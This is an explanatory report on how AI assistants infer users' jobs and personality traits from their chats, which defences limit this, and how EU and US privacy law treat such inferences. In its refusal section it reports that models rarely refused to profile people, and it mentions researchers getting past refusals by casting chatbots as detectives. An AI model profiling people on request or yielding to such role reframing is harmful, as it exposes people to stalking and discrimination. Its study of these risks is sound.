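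The researchers judged that the answers to 87% to 91% of the rewritten questions were still useful. Answers may not stay useful when a question depends on personal details. In one of their examples, a woman described her symptoms and a high blood sugar reading and asked about diabetes. A version of the tool replaced this with a general question about diagnosing diabetes from personal data and symptoms. The assistant can explain how doctors do that, but it can't comment on her reading because the rewritten question leaves it out.

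### Hiding a job from an assistant that helps with it

Occupation is the hardest attribute to hide in this way, because the work a user describes reveals it. A nurse can change "I gave her 5 mg at ten" to "a patient received 5 mg at ten" and leave out the hospital and the ward, but she has to include the drug, the dose and the chart if she needs help with them.

Weak clues also add up. Suppose that 1 user in 200 is a nurse, and that careful rewriting leaves each work question only 1.5 times as likely to come from a nurse as from someone else. If the questions are independent pieces of evidence, then after n of them:

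odds that the user is a nurse = (1/199) × 1.5ⁿ

Ten questions raise the probability from 0.5% to about 22%, and twenty raise it to 94%. The true probability would rise more slowly because one situation can prompt many questions. For example, a man who looks after his sick mother might ask about her medicines every week. Even so, rewriting each message separately can't solve the problem, and a tool that looked at the whole history would have to start removing questions.

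A person who uses an assistant for her work every day probably can't hide her occupation from it, but she can leave out her name, employer and town. These are usually unnecessary for the task and far more useful than her occupation to someone trying to find her. She could also divide her questions among several services so that each receives fewer of them, though she would have to explain her situation again each time.

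### Refusal

Models can also refuse to guess, but in 2023 they rarely did. When Staab and colleagues asked models to profile Reddit users, Meta's and OpenAI's refused none of the requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals concerned comments about subjects such as domestic violence, which may have set off a different safety filter.

*Beyond Memorization* is old for this field, but newer figures suggest little has changed. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) gives refusal rates for a more invasive task, in which AI agents link anonymous records to individuals. When the researchers presented the task as ordinary analysis, no model refused. When they made the purpose explicit, Claude 4.5 still almost never refused. GPT-5 refused 25% of the time if the evidence consisted of places and times and the request named a target, and about 5% of the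 time or less otherwise.

One explanation in the paper is that places and times attached to a name look like stalking, while personal traits and preferences look like routine analysis. If so, requests to guess someone's job or personality are among those that models are least likely to refuse. This fits the personality studies of 2026, in which researchers were able to get ratings from GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4-mini.

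The companies' published rules may allow such requests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, forbids them to answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, and users and app developers can't override this rule. Examples in the October 2025 edition include a mayor's personal phone number and the home addresses of a company's staff. But under another rule, models should help with limited requests to transform, analyse or classify text the user supplies, even if it contains private information.

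A request to read 50 comments and say what their author does for a living could fall under either rule. The user has supplied the text, which favours helping, but the exception covers only material drawn from that text, and an inferred job is arguably new information. OpenAI is clearer about one use of a personality profile. Its models must refuse to write a letter that exploits a particular neighbour's insecurities to change his vote.

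In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to help both the people it works with and society. These aims can conflict, for example when an employer wants Claude to rate its staff's neuroticism from their emails.

Rules about what a model will answer are also different from promises about what a company will do with its own data. ConductAtlas, a website that records companies' policies, quotes OpenAI's statement in its privacy policy that it doesn't process sensitive personal data to infer characteristics about consumers. A question about marking lab reports isn't obviously sensitive, so the statement may not rule out inferring that the person who asked it is a teacher.

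Some researchers want to make refusal part of the user's own defence. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* proposes editing a text so that a model either guesses wrongly or declines to guess. The editing aims to make this score as low as possible:

score = number of correct guesses − λ × number of refusals

A larger λ puts more weight on getting the model to refuse. But the user doesn't choose the model. Text that makes one model refuse may have no effect on another, and a trained classifier can't refuse at all.

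Stricter refusals would also have drawbacks. Adversarial anonymization depends on a model that will guess the author's attributes, so a model that always refused would be useless for finding out what a text reveals. The same request can come from a stalker or from someone checking her own post, and the model often can't distinguish between them. Anyone refused could switch to an open model or reframe the request, as Zhan and colleagues did by giving their chatbots the role of a detective.

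### Memory settings, deletion and local models

The remaining protections control who holds the text and for how long. They differ mainly in whom they protect against.

| Protection | Helps against | Does little against |
|---|---|---|
| Redacting names and places | People who search for stated details | A model that can use the remaining context |
| Rewriting a post before publishing it | People who read the post, and their models | The company whose model did the rewriting |
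| Refusal | People who openly ask that assistant to profile someone | People who use another model, and the provider itself |
| Turning memory off | The assistant in later chats | The assistant in the current chat, and the provider |
| Temporary chat | The assistant in later chats, and others who open the user's account | The provider, and on some work plans the employer |
| Deleting chats and memories | People who get into the account afterwards | Anyone who already has a copy |
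| Running a model on one's own device | The AI company and its advertisers | Other people who can use the device |

Turning off memory or opting out of model training doesn't stop an assistant from inferring a user's job from the current chat and adjusting its answers. Deletion is worthwhile, but Jarin and colleagues found that it can be incomplete.

Malki and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that few users engaged with chatbots' privacy settings and that many misunderstood what deletion and opting out of training would do.

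Running a model locally is the only option in the table that keeps the whole conversation from the provider. It also solves a problem with rewriting, because a user who asks ChatGPT to make a message anonymous gives OpenAI the original. Staab and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, rewrote texts almost as well as GPT-4, and that every local model they tried did better than Azure's redaction. But even at half a byte for each of its 70 billion parameters, a model of that size needs about 35 gigabytes of memory, more than most laptops have. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) applies distillation, a way of training one model on the output of another, to the same task. If a small distilled model can rewrite as well as a large one, more people could run it at home.

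Running a model locally keeps its inferences about the user from the company and its advertisers, but those inferences still affect its answers. For example, a copy of Llama on a nurse's own laptop may infer that she is a man and answer her accordingly.

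## How privacy law treats inferred attributes

Most people will keep using assistants that run on a company's servers, so the law partly determines what the company may do with its guesses about them. European law covers guesses about a person as well as facts. American law varies by state and often depends on how the company intends to use the guess.

### When a guess is personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The information needn't be true or come from that person. In the 2017 case *Nowak*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an examiner's comments on an exam paper were the candidate's personal data, although they were only opinions. So if an assistant saves a note that a user is a nurse, the note is personal data whether the user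 said so or the assistant inferred it.

Companies could cite an older ruling in their favor, *YS and Others* (2014), in which the same court held that an official's legal analysis of a residence application was not itself personal data, though the facts in it about the applicant were. By analogy, the law might not cover a model's reasoning about why someone might be a nurse, but it would almost certainly cover the model's conclusion.

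The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their work performance, health, interests or behaviour. Scoring a user's personality clearly fits this definition, and guessing their job probably does too. A company can legally profile users if it has one of the grounds the GDPR allows and tells them it is doing so.

In a 2023 case about Meta, C-252/21, the CJEU read those grounds strictly. Meta argued that personalised content was necessary for its contract with Facebook users. The court replied that usefulness wasn't enough, and that Meta could apparently offer the network without personalisation. It also held that Meta needed consent for personalised advertising. An assistant still works with its memory turned off, so its provider would struggle to argue that stored guesses are necessary. The provider could ask for consent, or claim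 a "legitimate interest" and weigh it against the user's interests, including what she could reasonably expect. Since people in the study by Wang and colleagues seldom noticed when a comment revealed a job, many users probably don't expect that inference.

Users also have rights over the data, but some of these work poorly for guesses.

| Right | What the user can demand | Difficulty with inferences |
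|---|---|---|
| Access | A copy of the data about her | The company must have stored the inference |
| Correction | Accurate data | "Nurse" is easy to check, "anxious" isn't |
| Erasure | Deletion, in some circumstances | The company can infer it again if it keeps the chats |
| Objection | An end to processing based on legitimate interests, and to any direct marketing | The company can sometimes override it, except for marketing |
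| Portability | The data she provided, in a form she can take elsewhere | Guesses don't count as data she provided |

The right of access covers a faithful copy of the data, so a memory summary that leaves out stored details wouldn't satisfy it. Companies can refuse abusive requests. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) describes a recent CJEU ruling, *Brillen Rottler*, under which even a first request can be abusive if someone has engineered it to gain an advantage. Dutch courts have since ruled against a man who sent about 90 requests to online shops and then claimed compensation. These rulings are unlikely to affect someone who just wants to see her own profile.

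Correcting an inferred attribute is harder. In a 2025 case about a gender record, summarised in Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the CJEU held that an authority may ask for relevant and sufficient evidence that a record is wrong, but not for proof of surgery. A user could use a payslip to show that she isn't a nurse, but if she filled in a personality questionnaire to show that she isn't anxious, she would give the company better data about her than it had before.

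Another rule restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as rejecting a job applicant. It probably wouldn't cover leaving direct flights out of someone's holiday suggestions.

### Jobs and traits that reveal protected facts

Article 9 of the GDPR bans, with exceptions, the processing of data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or union membership. It also covers health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data and biometric data used to identify people. It doesn't list occupation or personality, but some occupations indicate an attribute that it does list. For example, "parish priest" reveals a religion, "party organiser" suggests a political opinion, and a shop steward almost certainly belongs to a union.

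The leading ruling on data that indirectly reveals sensitive attributes is the CJEU's *Case C-184/20 Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022). Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an ethics commission had to publish most of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. That name usually shows whether a couple are of the same sex. The court held that publishing data from which readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation counts as processing specially protected data.

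A chat log differs from those declarations because nobody publishes it and deductions from it are usually much less certain. Later rulings have made both differences less important. The Meta case concerned data about visits to other websites, which the company collected but didn't publish. The CJEU held that Article 9 applies even if the information revealed is wrong and even if the company wasn't trying to obtain it.

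In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), the CJEU held that customers' orders for non-prescription medicines from a German pharmacist on Amazon were health data. A customer may be buying for somebody else, but the court held that a certain degree of probability is enough. According to HÄRTING's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*, the court's adviser had proposed a narrower test, noting that people often buy such medicines to keep in stock. By the court's reasoning, a question about a father's heart tablets is probably health data about somebody, even if the assistant wrongly concludes that the user is a nurse.

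In July 2026, the CJEU limited what counts as health data in *Case C-474/24*, which concerned four Austrian athletes who objected to the online publication of their doping bans. The court held that a ban alone is not, in principle, health data, and that even naming the substance generally reveals too little to count. Naming it can count if other information about the athlete makes it possible to deduce something about their health. This matters for chat logs because a year of messages can easily supply that other information, even though a single message may reveal very little.

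In countries where most nurses belong to a union, a user labeled "nurse" is probably a union member. If such a probability were enough to give a label special protection, nearly all occupations would be specially protected somewhere. The doping ruling suggests that the court wouldn't go that far, but the court hasn't decided the point.

Neuroticism is the Big Five trait most likely to fall under Article 9, since its facets include anxiety and depression, and health data include data about mental health. Using a model whose neuroticism scores are barely better than chance could break the rule as easily as using an accurate one. This seems right, because a false record of depression can do as much harm as a true one.

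Under the Meta ruling, the ban also covers ordinary data that a company collects together with sensitive data and can't separate when collecting it, unless an exception applies. One sensitive item is enough, and almost any long chat log contains one. The exception for information that people have clearly made public doesn't fit private chats, so the obvious remaining exception is explicit consent. Read literally, the ruling would require that consent from nearly every European who regularly uses an assistant, though the court doesn't seem to have applied the ruling to an assistant yet.

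Britain is more lenient. According to Mondaq's *May you inadvertently be processing special category data*, the British regulator asks whether the company intends to infer something sensitive or to treat people differently because of it. So a chat log that happens to suggest depression may get no special protection until the company tries to infer depression from it or to treat the user differently because of it.

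### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Its amendments to the GDPR have not become law. EU governments agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026 and rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position. The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments in *Ranking* (2026).

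The most important proposal for chat logs is an exception to Article 9 for developing and running AI. It would apply only when a company doesn't aim to process sensitive data but some remains anyway, according to a paper from the Council of the EU, where the governments negotiate. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the governments have added safeguards.

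The exception would make a provider's intention matter again, after the Meta ruling had held it irrelevant. It would help a provider whose users happen to mention their illnesses, but it shouldn't help one whose assistant saves the note "User has anxiety". That provider might still argue that it never aimed to collect health data and that the model wrote the note unprompted.

The governments also want to simplify how organisations handle "unfounded or excessive" requests. This could affect workers, such as the Uber drivers who have used access requests to defend their employment rights. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights.

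### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans some systems that infer people's emotions or attributes from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, but these bans don't cover inferring personality from text alone. One forbids emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Another forbids using biometric data to deduce people's race, political opinions, union membership, religion or sexual orientation. An employer's software could therefore infer from typed messages that a worker is upset without breaking the first ban, but might break it by inferring the same thing from her voice. The Commission's guidelines also treat the way someone types as biometric, so inferring her mood from her keystrokes could also be illegal.

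Two of the Act's other bans can apply to text. The first prohibits using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. The second prohibits scoring people over time on their behaviour or on "inferred or predicted" personality characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the context the data came from. A landlord who rejected tenants because their chats with an assistant suggested low conscientiousness could well break the second ban.

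Systems that screen job applicants, or assign work based on personal traits, are legal but classed as "high-risk". Their makers must manage risks, check the quality of their data and allow for human oversight. Most of the interview chatbots described earlier would be high-risk if employers used them for hiring. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the governments provisionally agreed on the amending law on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*.

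### California and the rest of the United States

The California Consumer Privacy Act comes closer than the GDPR to naming inferred occupations and personality traits. Its definition of personal information includes "professional or employment-related information", as well as inferences about a person's characteristics, "psychological trends", predispositions, attitudes and abilities. But inferences count as personal information only when a business draws them "to create a profile about a consumer", a condition quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Attorney General Issues Opinion Interpreting "Inferences" Under CCPA* (2022).

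In *Opinion No. 20-303*, Bonta and Lee (2022) concluded for California's attorney general that when Californians ask what a business knows about them, the answer must include inferences the business generated itself. WilmerHale's *California Office of the Attorney General Clarifies What Constitutes an Inference* (2022) explains that this applies only if the inference comes from personal information and the business uses it to build a profile. An assistant that saves "User works night shifts" for later chats is probably building a profile, but one that guesses a user's time zone to set one reminder and then discards the guess probably isn't.

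The business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets, as Kelley Drye's *California AG's First CCPA Opinion Takes a Broad View of the Right* notes. A user might therefore learn that a company has labelled her anxious, but not how its model produced that label. Courts usually give weight to the Attorney General's opinions but don't have to follow them.

Californians can also correct inaccurate information. Their right to delete is narrower because it covers only information that a business collected from them, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover inferences the company produced itself. They can limit some uses of sensitive information, including health data, but businesses that don't use it to infer characteristics about them are exempt. That exemption probably explains the similar wording in OpenAI's privacy policy.

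Some other states regulate sensitive inferences more directly. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company derives from non-health data, including by machine learning. Colorado's privacy rules require consent for inferences about matters such as health or religion. They make an exception if, among other conditions, the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable person and the company deletes the inference within 24 hours.

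Laws written for chatbots add less protection against inference. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. To comply, operators must detect those users, and the law doesn't stop them from inferring other attributes. Utah restricts advertising based on what people type to mental health chatbots, but the restriction doesn't cover general assistants.

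Federal law regulates how an inferred attribute is used more than the inference itself. A company that regularly sold personality reports on job applicants to employers would probably fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers reports on "personal characteristics" and requires reasonable procedures to make them accurate. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads users about profiling. An employer who rejected an applicant because a model's output suggested she had an anxiety disorder could break disability law, even if she didn't have one.

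### The case for a right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that the GDPR protects the data people hand over much better than the conclusions companies draw from them. They pointed to rulings such as *YS*, and to the difficulty of correcting an opinion or a prediction. Their proposed right would cover "high-risk" inferences, meaning ones that invade privacy or damage reputations, or that companies can't easily verify but use for important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain:

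- why it is acceptable to draw the inference from this kind of data
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose
- whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable

People could then challenge an inference that they thought unreasonable.

The last requirement would be useful for personality inferences. At the accuracy typical for social media posts, fewer than half of the people a model rates in the top third on a trait belong there. An employer would find it hard to argue that such ratings are reliable enough to justify rejecting an applicant. For occupation, a company would first have to measure how accurate its inferences are on real chats.

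Regulators could arguably demand much of this without a new right, because the GDPR already requires personal data to be accurate and processing to be fair. CJEU rulings since 2019 have also strengthened protection for sensitive inferences. But they mostly concern which data get special protection, not how reliable an inference must be, and they offer little protection against inferences about traits such as conscientiousness.

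Requiring providers to justify inferences in advance raises more serious problems of practicality and privacy. An assistant may make several guesses in every conversation, too many for its provider to justify individually. The provider could instead justify a type of inference, such as occupation, but to show that its guesses are reliable it would need to know many users' real jobs, and so would have to collect more personal data. In the United States, a right to this justification could also conflict with freedom of speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech when it struck down a Vermont law on the use of doctors' prescribing records.

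Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues also sometimes objected to correct inferences because the system didn't need the information. Wachter and Mittelstadt's first two requirements address this objection, but they leave regulators and courts to decide what is acceptable.

### Inferences that nobody writes down

All of these rights work best when there is a record. If a model's activations represent a user as a nurse for the few seconds it takes to write an answer, and nobody saves the activations, there will be no copy to send her if she later asks for one.

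The activations could still be personal data while they exist. They relate to an identifiable user, they can change how the assistant treats her, and researchers have used probes to read information about users from them. A company could reply that it can't interpret the activations because it has never built a decoder. Courts don't seem to have settled the question. Since 2025, California law has recognised that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. That removes one argument about format, but a guess that disappears after one answer would hardly count as a profile. Such a guess would also often meet Colorado's 24-hour condition.

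Forcing companies to decode and record everything their models infer would make the right of access work, but it would also create files that many users don't want. Regulators could instead test the assistant's behavior by sending it pairs of conversations that differ only in a cue to the user's identity, as Yan and colleagues did with film recommendations, and checking whether the advice or the prices change. The GDPR already requires companies to assess high-risk processing in advance, and these tests could be part of that assessment. Discrimination law can also apply to the outcome even if no one proves what the activations contained, though a single user would rarely know that other people got better answers.

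### "Probably a nurse, and anxious"

Suppose a chemistry teacher asks an assistant several times about her father's heart tablets, and once says that she dreads a meeting. The assistant saves the note "User is probably a nurse, and anxious". The table compares her legal position in France and in California, assuming the provider is large enough for California's law to apply.

| Question | France | California |
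|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover the note? | Yes | Probably, since the assistant keeps it as part of a profile |
| Is "nurse" specially protected? | Probably not | No |
| Is "anxious" specially protected? | Probably, if it suggests something about her mental health | Possibly, as health information |
| Can the provider use the note to choose ads? | Probably only with her consent, which must be explicit for health data | Often yes, but she can opt out of some uses |
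| Can she get a copy? | Yes | Yes |
| Can she have it corrected? | "Nurse" easily, "anxious" with difficulty | Much the same |
| Can she have it deleted? | Usually, for example by withdrawing consent | Unclear, because the provider generated it |

Both laws still apply to the note even though it says "probably". In France, the word might help the provider against a complaint about accuracy, because it marks "nurse" as a guess. It doesn't help with "anxious", which could describe her mood that day, her temperament or an illness. "User was nervous about a meeting on Tuesday" would be more accurate and less likely to count as health data.

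If her school obtained the note through a work account and used it to judge her, the consequences would be more serious. In France, the school would need its own legal basis for using the note, and software that evaluated staff on such traits could be high-risk under the AI Act. In California, disability law could apply if the school treated her worse because it thought she had an anxiety disorder. The state's privacy law also covers employees, but it generally applies to businesses, so a public school would be exempt.

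In practice, her fastest option would be to delete the note in the app, if the app shows it. To stop the assistant from repeating the guess based on the old chats, the provider could save a new note that she isn't a nurse.
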